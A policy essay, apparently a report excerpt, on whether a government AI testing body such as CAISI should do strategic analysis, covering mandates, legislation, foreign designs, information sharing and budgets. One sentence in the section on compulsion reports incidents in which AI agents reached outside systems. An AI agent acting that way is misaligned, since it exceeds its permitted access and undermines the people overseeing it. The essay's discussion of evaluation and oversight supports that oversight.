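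There is good evidence that the knowledge is scarce. IFP reports that competition keeps much of it secret, and that what is public tends to circulate among experts rather than agencies. Policymakers get few briefings, and those are usually general and cautious. CNAS finds that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies. Both organisations campaign for more expertise in government, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. However, CISA waited several weeks for Claude Mythos, which supports their account.

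It is less clear that the testers already know enough to do strategic analysis. They know how models perform, including some unreleased ones, but much less about how companies make them, which matters for any forecast. IFP itself writes that a government team able to track AI progress and competition "largely doesn't exist", and that CAISI's budget of $15 million is too small for its tasks. The testers would therefore need to expand before they had the knowledge that the premise assumes.

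In August 2026 IFP proposed closing this gap by placing CAISI staff inside frontier companies. The staff would learn about major research projects, models the companies use only internally, and how seriously managers take risk. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues had already called for a lead institution that could work both inside and outside the companies while protecting their trade secrets.

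Even if the testers know the most, they could pass their knowledge to somebody else. The best reason to involve them directly is that details get lost when they do. An official who hears that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average may conclude that it can't finish one. The testers know that it finished once in ten attempts, against a network with no defenders, but an outside analyst may not know to ask about that. This is a good reason for testers to stay involved until the advice is ready, but it doesn't require them to be in charge.

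The two think tanks differ on how far the testers' role should go. CNAS wants CAISI to be the federal centre of technical expertise and the lead agency on AI risks. But it wants a working group led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House's science office to coordinate on national security. The group would report regularly to Congress on risks and policy options. CNAS also wants contingency plans for AI risks, so that officials could act faster in a crisis.

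IFP wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. CAISI would inform overall White House policy on frontier AI and supply other agencies with "evaluations, analyses, and recommendations", for example on biological risks for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and on financial risks for the Treasury. In 2025 IFP had asked for regular reports predicting how new models would affect national security, and for guidance on policy details such as the technical limits in export controls. So IFP wants the testers to measure, estimate, work out options and recommend, while leaving decisions to politicians.

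### Objections to giving testers the job

Giving policy advice can bias a testing body's measurements. If the body has advised a minister to keep export controls, its staff have a reason to find next time that the controls are working. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 14 or 20 points depending on how the same nine benchmarks were weighted, and staff may favor the weighting that supports their earlier advice without being dishonest. The body can reduce this risk by choosing its tests in advance, publishing the separate scores, and keeping testers and advisers in different teams, although both teams would still answer to the same director.

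As a middle course, testers could supply estimates and options but recommend nothing. They might tell the health minister that repairs to hospital software would take seven months and that open-weight models will probably catch up in five to twelve months, then list what else the ministry could do and leave the choice to the minister. Zelikow and colleagues defend the underlying principle that evaluators should present risks alongside social benefits, but democratic government should decide how to balance them.

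Whoever writes the list of options still has some influence. Licensing a model looks moderate when the only alternatives are banning it and doing nothing, but stricter when the list also includes warning users and paying for safer alternatives. Other agencies should therefore be able to add options, and the testers should explain why they left out any obvious ones.

Developers may also share less with a body that gives strategic advice. A company may hesitate to hand over an unreleased model for safety testing if the same people will soon advise on whether to restrict its sale. IFP lists industry's trust among NIST's advantages, and advisory work could reduce that trust. There is little direct evidence either way. In the best-documented case, UK AISI lost access in September 2026 after a White House request, which had nothing to do with advice.

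CNAS expects voluntary sharing to fall short in any case, because companies will have more to lose from openness over time. It wants the White House's science office and CAISI to prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary system fails. Compulsion would weaken the objection, though a reluctant company could still hand over only what the rules list. IFP suggests that CAISI contract with the companies, for instance to subsidise computing power for their safety researchers. This might earn goodwill, but it would create a different problem, because CAISI would then be funding, testing and giving advice about the same companies.

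Testers also lack economic and diplomatic skills. Somebody who can explain how a model breaks into a network usually can't estimate what a ban would cost electricity companies or predict how the Chinese government would respond to it. Some of the missing skills can be found elsewhere in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. IFP points out that the department also houses the bureau that runs export controls, leading government specialists in semiconductors, and analysts of the AI industry. Diplomats and intelligence officers work in other agencies, so foreign policy questions would need a joint team. The lack of these skills is a strong reason for testers not to work alone, but hardly a reason to leave them out of such a team.

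Finally, a small body that takes on analysis may do less testing. For example, a body with 40 technical staff might run 40 evaluations a year, 20 of which bear on a real decision. If eight staff move to analysis, the other 32 will run 32 evaluations. The number that bear on a decision will rise only if the analysts' guidance raises their share from 50% to more than 62.5% (20 out of 32). Funding extra staff would avoid this trade-off, but the analysts would probably still have to help with testing in an emergency, such as the week of the Kimi K3 assessment, when officials would also want advice.

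### Two earlier offices

Two US offices show what can happen when strategic analysis has its own office. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get its own advice on technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. Congressional committees requested studies, and OTA set up advisory panels for the studies with members from industry, universities and interest groups. It explained the policy options and their likely effects without recommending one.

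The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports. In 1983, for instance, it found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them for that purpose.

Avoiding recommendations did not keep OTA out of political fights. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who judged a near-perfect missile defence in space too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. President Reagan had made missile defence a central aim, and Pentagon officials attacked the paper. A technical estimate can contradict a government's policy as plainly as a recommendation can, so the middle course would not protect a testing body from anger over its findings.

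Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. The new Republican majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and critics complained that OTA's studies took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. Slow studies would be a bigger problem in AI. An 18-month study begun when DeepSeek V4 Pro was released in April 2026 would appear in October 2027, but stronger Chinese models were already available by autumn 2026.

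The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA) worked much more privately. President Nixon created it in 1973 as an internal think tank to look 20 to 30 years ahead, according to the encyclopaedia article *Office of Net Assessment*. A net assessment compares the present strength, trends and prospects of two countries' forces. It resembles an estimate of the AI capability gap but covers a much wider range of evidence.

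ONA had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. CNAS (2025) credits it with anticipating the return of great-power competition and China's military challenge several decades in advance. But people remember successful forecasts better than failed ones, and outsiders can't calculate ONA's success rate because much of its work is secret. Senator Chuck Grassley had long complained that ONA spent money on outside research of doubtful value and neglected actual net assessments.

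On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close ONA, reassign all its staff and cancel related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The Pentagon's spokesman announced the same day that the department would rebuild ONA to fit its strategic priorities, according to Bertuca's *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025). The Pentagon later restored ONA with a smaller budget.

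OTA served both parties in Congress and published its work, while ONA mostly advised one minister in private. Neither design protected the office once the people it served stopped wanting it. A minister who closed a testing body over its unwelcome strategic advice would end its testing too. Companies and agencies that use the tests would have a reason to defend the body, but they might accept losing the analysis if the testing continued.

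### What outside groups can work out

Independent groups already do some of this analysis, sometimes within days. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so:

loss = −(average of ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If *p* is always one in four, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same thing as e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely pieces.

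Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 14% a year afterwards.

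An official could easily misread this as AI becoming more capable seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points out that pretraining loss leaves out this later work.

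The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast decline may be partly a catch-up that will soon end. Mowshowitz also mentions concerns that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces.

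Outsiders can't settle these questions with the published figures. They would want to know how much computing power each model took and which methods changed. They also can't rerun the measurement, because OpenAI used text from its private code. A second company's data would help. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. If that curve also bends in early 2026, OpenAI's earlier troubles can't fully explain the bend.

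A company can give an outside group more access and still control what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. Even with access, METR remained uncertain, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

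Outside estimates can also seem to conflict. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. In August, IFP reported that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had begun a steeper trend. Epoch AI's two results are compatible if progress sped up when reasoning models arrived and then continued at the faster rate. The disagreement with Anthropic is harder to resolve without the company's data, so an official who has to make a decision needs somebody who can ask for it.

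### Dividing the work

On this evidence, the testing body should supply estimates and draft options, and a small team at the centre of government should set the questions and make recommendations. The central team would include economists and diplomats, and testers would stay in the discussion until the advice was ready. Outside groups would check the estimates and publish their disagreements. This is close to the CNAS plan, except that testers would not recommend policy.

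The question about pretraining loss shows how the work could be divided. The central team asks whether the acceleration is likely to last, because if it does, the next big jump in hacking ability would come sooner. The testing body then asks several developers to let it measure their models' loss on the same private text. It divides each model's total loss by the number of characters, so that it can compare models that split text differently. It also asks the developers, in confidence, how much computing power they used to train each model.

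If loss has fallen faster at several companies for the same computing power, better methods are probably spreading, and the pace may well continue. If it has fallen faster only at OpenAI, the company is more likely to be catching up. An outside group with access to the same figures reports whether it agrees. The central team can then advise the minister on whether to pay for more software repairs now or wait for the next set of results.

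## Writing the mandate

A testing body that asks developers for their training figures, and hands draft options to a team at the centre of government, needs permission to do both. That permission comes from its mandate, the tasks and powers that a law, an executive order or a minister gives it. For strategic work, a mandate has to answer six questions:

- What may the body study? If its mandate covers only dangerous abilities, it may have no authority to measure how many companies use foreign models.
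- What information can it get? Developers hold most of the useful figures, and the body may be able to demand them or only to ask.
- Whom may it advise? A good estimate is of little use if it has to pass through three layers of a department with other priorities.
- What may it publish, and what must it publish? Outside groups can check only what they can see.
- Can it regulate? Companies are likely to speak more carefully to a body that can fine them.
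- How long will it last? A trend in AI capabilities takes years of comparable measurements.

The form of the mandate determines who can change it. Congress has to vote to repeal a statute, but a president can revoke an executive order at any time, and a minister's statement of aims is even easier to replace. President Biden signed the main US order on safe AI in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

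### The US mandate today

CAISI's mandate comes from a June 2025 statement by Commerce Secretary Lutnick, not from a statute. The statement lists six tasks, including assessing the state of international AI competition. The Commerce Department also promised that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. These tasks leave room for a good deal of strategic work. But the statement gives CAISI no power to demand information, no right to be consulted when the White House makes policy, no rules on publication and no guarantee that it will last.

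Two later documents repeated the strategic task, but neither made it legally binding. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that CAISI assess US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of competition, and that it study Chinese models for political censorship. In March 2026 CAISI listed its own focus areas, which include tracking competition with China. It published the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, so the staff evidently took the task seriously even though no statute required it.

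Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave an important part of AI testing to other agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

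The division is consistent with Lutnick's statement, which put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations only, but it makes forecasting harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA's threshold is equivalent to 900 points on CAISI's scale, the best open-weight model scores 800, and open-weight models gain 25 points a month. They would reach the threshold in about four months. A CAISI analyst who doesn't know the threshold can report the score and the pace but can't work out the date. Some CAISI staff may have the clearance to learn the threshold, but the order doesn't guarantee that anyone will tell them.

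The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches should come first. CISA must make security tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tasks cover much of what a government would do if cyber defenders had a head start. But comparing the speed of repairs with the lag of open-weight models now requires data from several agencies, and the order doesn't assign anyone to combine them.

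The 30-day window could give government defenders an extra month if a developer hands over a model that much earlier than it otherwise would. But if the developer makes room for the review by delaying its partners' access, hospitals and banks lose a month. The Congressional Research Service also points out that a major developer may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the danger.

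The testing body's place in the government has shifted without any change in the law. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to The Information, as summarised by Reuters in October. The three senior officials whom the White House planned to move would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November ABC News carried a report that the White House had recently asked the body's officials to report to it informally.

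President Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). The force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. It could grow into the central team that strategic work needs, but Lutnick's statement gives the testers no right to join it.

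### The AI Security and Innovation Act

A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the body in statute for the first time and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The bill's text of 16 June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026) would keep the centre inside NIST. It would allow but not require the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the centre or make it a separate agency.

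The director would have to assess trends in AI development in the United States and in "foreign adversaries", and compare their capabilities on key milestones. A cross-reference to defence law limits the adversaries to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because the law would require estimates like the eight-month gap, a new Commerce Secretary could not simply drop them. The director would choose the milestones, which leaves a technical choice to technical staff, but a director who wanted a reassuring result could pick milestones that only US models had passed.

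The Commerce Secretary would also have to report yearly to two congressional committees on the state of international competition and on any new capabilities that may affect national or economic security. Because the report would cover both present capabilities and those plausible "in the upcoming years", the centre would have to forecast capabilities as well as measure them.

The bill's list of duties has gaps. It doesn't mention the adoption of foreign AI systems, which Lutnick's statement covers and which officials need to know about when they consider banning Chinese models. It also omits the benefits of AI and comparisons with allies such as the UK and South Korea. The director could probably fill some of these gaps under a clause that allows any other action necessary for the centre's general purposes, which include maintaining US leadership in AI. But a small staff tends to drop optional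 work first when it is busy.

The bill would include the director in any interagency process on AI policy convened by the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council and the White House science office. The testers could then learn which decisions were coming before they chose their tests, and could correct misreadings of test results immediately.

A seat does not come with a vote, though, and the White House could avoid the clause by settling a question informally or letting another agency run the process. The Super Intelligence Force may be an example of the second route, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is outside the Executive Office of the President.

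The director could also send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the science office. This would be useful when the Commerce Department has interests of its own. For example, the department promotes American exports, so its leaders may be slow to pass on a finding that a popular American model is easy to misuse. Allowing the director to make recommendations goes beyond the division of work proposed earlier, in which only the central team makes them, but the director would not be required to make any and could present only options.

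The advice has to fall within the centre's duties. A warning that open-weight models will match today's best hacking models in five months clearly qualifies. A proposal to pay the maintainers of open-source software is more doubtful, since most of that software has nothing to do with AI. The National Security Council also wouldn't have to reply to the advice. A stronger clause would require a written reply within, for example, 30 days to any recommendation the director marked as urgent.

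The bill would let the director publish evaluations of particular US and foreign systems "as the Director determines appropriate". This permission doesn't cover the comparisons between countries, which come under a different paragraph. The bill doesn't forbid publishing them, but a department that disliked an estimate of the gap could use the difference in wording to withhold it. Because publication is optional, the bill would not have prevented the halt to CAISI's public reports in 2026. Congress could instead require a public summary of each major assessment unless the director gave the committees a written reason for secrecy. That would protect classified details and make it harder to stop publishing unnoticed.

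The bill's rules on company data may have the largest effect on strategy. Information a developer gives the centre would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could make it public only with the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities.

These protections should encourage companies to share more, which partly answers the objection that they would withhold information from a body that gives strategic advice. A company could disclose how much computing power it used to train a model without fearing that a regulator would use the figure against it. Officials could still use the figure to forecast progress, plan software repairs or prepare for talks with China, because none of these uses involves regulating the company.

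A problem arises when the best response is a restriction. Suppose a developer warns the centre that an unreleased model can help novices make a dangerous pathogen. The government could use the warning to stock up on medicines, but apparently could not use it to make the developer delay the release, even if another law gave it that power. An agency that wanted to force a delay would have to find the evidence independently and be ready to prove that it had.

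It is also unclear whether the protection covers the centre's own test results, since the developer supplies the model but not the results. If it does, analysts would have good evidence for spending and diplomacy but could not use it for rules, which would distort their comparison of the options. If it does not, companies would get less protection than they expect. An exception for imminent danger to life would remove the worst case and probably reduce trust only slightly.

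The centre itself would have no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority, and its agreements with developers would stay voluntary. It would have to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system" within 180 days, but meeting that definition would give a developer no new duties. The NSA would apply its own definition of a "covered frontier model", so a model could be covered for one purpose and not the other. The centre's testers could truthfully tell companies that they are not inspectors, but the centre could not require anyone to hand over an internal model, and the lack of such models would remain the largest gap in its estimates of the US lead.

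The whole mandate would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the mandate would end in early 2032. That would allow time for ten half-yearly measurements of the gap. Congress would then have to consider whether a mandate written in 2026 still suited the technology, but the director would have to seek renewal from politicians who might dislike the latest findings.

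The sunset would also end the bill's confidentiality rules, because they are in the section that expires and the bill has no provision for keeping them in force. A company that shared its training figures in 2031 would lose this protection within months, although general trade secret laws would still apply. Companies may therefore share less as the date approaches. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that keeps the protection for information the centre already holds when the section expires.

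### The bill's progress and its rivals

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte withdrew amendments on funding and hiring, and expected the right amount of money to be clearer once the bill was ready for the House floor. The bill has not become law. If it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

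Obernolte has also proposed a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would combine a statute for CAISI with provisions on frontier model safety and on monitoring AI's effects on workers. The workforce data would fill one of the gaps that capability tests leave.

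The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). California, for instance, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. If a federal law cancelled such duties without replacing them, government analysts would have less information. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

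The FRONTIER Act would put more pressure on developers. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, backed by Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. Its requirements would vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Officials would no longer depend on developers' goodwill to learn of serious incidents. But outside auditors would do some of the checking, so the testing body might miss useful details unless the auditors had to share them.

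*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. This emergency power would add little to strategy unless the government could also learn of the danger in time.

In September, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that companies would have to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text.

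They were also still arguing over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. For strategy, who runs the tests matters more than the power to block a release, because government testers can reuse their results to estimate capability gaps and forecast progress, whereas private testers may give officials only a pass or a fail.

All of these proposals faced political obstacles. In mid-September Congress was far from a consensus and President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

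### Designs in other countries

UK AISI is a unit of a ministry, with no statute and no legal powers of its own. Ministers created and renamed it, and they could change its aims without asking Parliament. This suits strategic work in one respect, because the staff belong to the department that makes AI policy and need no special right to advise it. The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when UK AISI lost early access to new models and had no legal means to insist on it.

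The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, it can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission, to which the office belongs, has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million for refusing to supply information.

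However, the office can use these powers only for enforcement, either to check whether a developer complies with the law or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It can't use them just to learn how far European developers trail American ones. A separate Commission decision tasks the office with monitoring AI markets and technologies but gives it no power to demand data for that purpose.

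Japan assigns AI strategy and testing to different bodies. A law passed in 2025 created an AI strategy headquarters, which consists of the cabinet under the prime minister. The AI Safety Institute coordinates technical work across ministries and agencies and has no regulatory power. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the law sets no penalties for those that don't. This arrangement makes it clear who decides strategy, but the law doesn't guarantee that the headquarters will use the institute's findings.

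| Body | Legal basis | Power to compel information | Link to strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Commerce Secretary's statement | None | Whatever the White House allows |
| Centre under Obernolte's bill | Statute, for five years | None | Seat in White House processes, direct advice |
| UK AISI | Ministerial decision | None | Part of the ministry that makes AI policy |
| EU AI Office | EU law and a Commission decision | Yes, with fines | Monitors markets, but can't demand data for this |
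| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Government decision | None | Supports ministries, while the cabinet sets strategy |

Several of these bodies work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 with ten members as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The network has no power over its members or over companies, but it can help members agree on methods. If Japan and the UK have run the same test as the United States, they are more likely to accept a US estimate based on it.

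China is not a member, and Obernolte's bill would make direct work with Chinese testers harder. It would let the centre share information and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except those in the four adversary countries. This exception is not quite a ban, but the US testers would probably need separate authority if the United States and China wanted to use shared tests to support an agreement on warning defenders before a release.

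### Compulsion or cooperation

The hardest choice in the mandate is whether to require developers to give the government information. CAISI has obtained a lot through voluntary agreements, and engineers who want a test to go well can explain how to get the best performance from a model. A company under a legal order may send only what the order lists. But without an order, it can withhold the facts that matter most to strategy, such as how capable its internal models are.

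Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are six leading developers. Four voluntarily share 80% of what the testers want to know and two share nothing, for an average of 53%. If a new law makes all six share 60%, the average rises, but the testers learn less from the four that used to cooperate. At these rates of sharing, compulsion raises the average only if fewer than three-quarters of the developers would cooperate voluntarily.

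The average may be the wrong measure, because it treats every company and question alike. The law gives officials a worse answer if they want to know how capable the best model is and a cooperative company built it. But it helps if they want to know whether any developer has a model that could attack power grids, since two silent companies are enough to leave that question unanswered.

Recent behaviour suggests that developers cooperate more when under pressure. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators embedded access. OpenAI promised to match this, but Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made no similar commitment, according to Lau and colleagues. At the end of the month, six companies signed the White House accord, which commits them to external auditors and an independent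 committee to review the findings. No law required these commitments, though senators were negotiating one.

Experience in Europe also shows that legal powers can coexist with cooperation. Most leading developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, knowing that fines would become possible a year later, though Meta refused. But the power to fine is too new to show how companies will behave once the Commission uses it.

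The US government has also compelled AI developers to act without a new statute. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report training runs and safety test results. The Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect industry's compliance. A company that has received such an order may be slower to volunteer its next model for testing, so the government could lose cooperation without gaining a regular supply of information.

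Requiring developers to report a few facts is worth the likely loss of goodwill, but requiring them to undergo testing probably isn't at present. Each large developer could be required to report, in confidence, when an internal model clearly outperforms its best public one, how much computing power it used for training, and any serious incident. Reporting these facts takes little effort and reveals few technical secrets. Detailed testing depends much more on willing engineers, so it should stay voluntary for as long as the main developers take part. Congress could keep in reserve a power to require testing, as CNAS has proposed.

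An office other than the testing body, such as the Commerce Department's export control bureau, should collect the reports so that the testers can keep their working relationship with the companies. The testers and the central team would both need to see the reports. The ban on regulatory use should not cover these reports, or the government could learn of a danger and be unable to act.

Developers might still argue over what "clearly outperforms" means, and only the US government would receive the reports. But analysts would know when a US lab's internal model outperformed its public one, and would have to guess only about Chinese labs.

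## Staffing and funding the work

Access to developers' figures is of little use without people who can work out what the figures mean for policy, and testing bodies have mostly hired technical specialists instead. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees. Most were computer scientists, engineers and machine learning experts, and some were national security experts with a technical focus.

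| Skill | A question it helps to answer | Where a government might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | What would a ban on Chinese models cost US utilities? | Commerce Department, universities |
| Intelligence analysis | How many advanced chips do Chinese laboratories have? | Intelligence agencies |
| Forecasting | When will open-weight models match today's best hacking models? | Independent research groups |
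| Subject expertise | Would a model's advice work in a real laboratory? | Energy Department, universities |
| Briefing | What does the minister need to know before this week's decision? | Ministers' offices, the White House |

Forecasting skill takes time to judge. A forecaster might say there is a 70% chance that an open-weight model will complete a certain network attack by June, and check in June. One result is little evidence of the forecaster's skill. But if only 10 of 20 forecasts made at 70% come true, when about 14 should, the forecaster is probably overconfident, because bad luck alone would lead to a record that poor only about 5% of the time.

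UK AISI has a broader mix of staff. The Star reports that they came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, so at least one senior person knew both the test results and the decisions ministers faced.

### What the Institute for Progress thinks it would cost

IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI, the US body, needs. It listed the tasks that the Commerce Secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan had given CAISI, then estimated the staff each would need after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations. It put the cost at $26 million a year for a "limited" centre and $84 million for an "equipped" one.

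The estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gives about $350,000 per technical post. The multiplier comes from NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries. The equipped centre has four workstreams. The last column below shows each workstream's cost divided by $350,000, assuming the cost covers only staff.

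| Workstream | Cost a year | Approximate posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2m | 29 |

These add up to $52 million, so $32 million of the equipped centre's "up to" $84 million lies outside the four workstreams. IFP adds one support post for every six to ten technical ones, 10% for overhead, and then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. Applying these rates in turn brings $52 million to between $74 million and $79 million, which accounts for most of the $32 million.

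Nearly half of the workstream money goes to building tests and standards. The third workstream covers both running the tests and analysing international competition, and in a busy month the testing could easily take up most of the 39 posts. IFP counts the people who brief officials as support staff. Both choices make sense for a testing body, but a strategy unit would probably plan for its analysts and briefers first and then decide which tests they needed.

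### What the limited version leaves out

The limited centre would still run its main evaluations on new American and foreign models, so it could keep producing figures like the eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It could do only "basic research" on foreign adoption of AI and international competition. The equipped centre would produce state-of-the-art analysis of competition and work with the intelligence agencies to decide what information to collect about foreign AI projects.

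Losing the intelligence work matters most, because the limited centre would have little say in whether anyone collected the data on Chinese laboratories' chips that could help explain the gap. It would also have minimal involvement in the planned reporting centre for AI-enabled attacks.

This part of the work is cheap compared with testing. At IFP's rate, an eight-person strategy team would cost $2.8 million a year. It could have two economists, two intelligence analysts, a forecaster, a biologist, a cybersecurity expert and a person who prepares briefings. The team would take up 28% of a $10 million budget, but about 3% of an $84 million one. A budget of $20–27 million could accommodate it if the director protected its posts.

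### How many people $10 million buys

At $350,000 per post, $10 million would pay for 28 posts and leave only $200,000 for computing, contracts and everything else. With IFP's additions for overhead, contracts and computing, each employee costs about $454,000, so $10 million would pay for 22 people, including two or three support staff.

CAISI's actual cost per person has been higher still. It had about $15 million for 2026 and 20 to 30 employees, or $500,000 to $750,000 per employee. Vacancies may explain some of the difference, and CAISI also spends heavily on computing. At those rates, $10 million would pay for only 13 to 20 people.

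IFP applies the same salary to everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. These errors partly cancel out. IFP also assumes, more doubtfully, that evaluations will run for many years before they need major updates, so the engineers who build them can later move to other work. But CAISI's mathematics benchmarks barely distinguished the leading models in spring 2026, and CAISI changed its test suite within about two months. If tests become outdated that quickly, few engineers will be able to move, and a government that wants strategic analysis will have to fund it from the start.

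### What Congress has provided

Congress gave the US body $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. The 2026 funding had no guaranteed minimum, because the wording was "up to" $10 million, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ.

The body also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. IFP splits the loan evenly between fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brings its total for 2026 to $15 million. The loan was for building evaluation tools, testing models and helping agencies adopt AI safely, so the stated purposes for a third of the 2026 budget did not include competition with China. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, and without a replacement for the loan, the budget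 falls back to $10 million.

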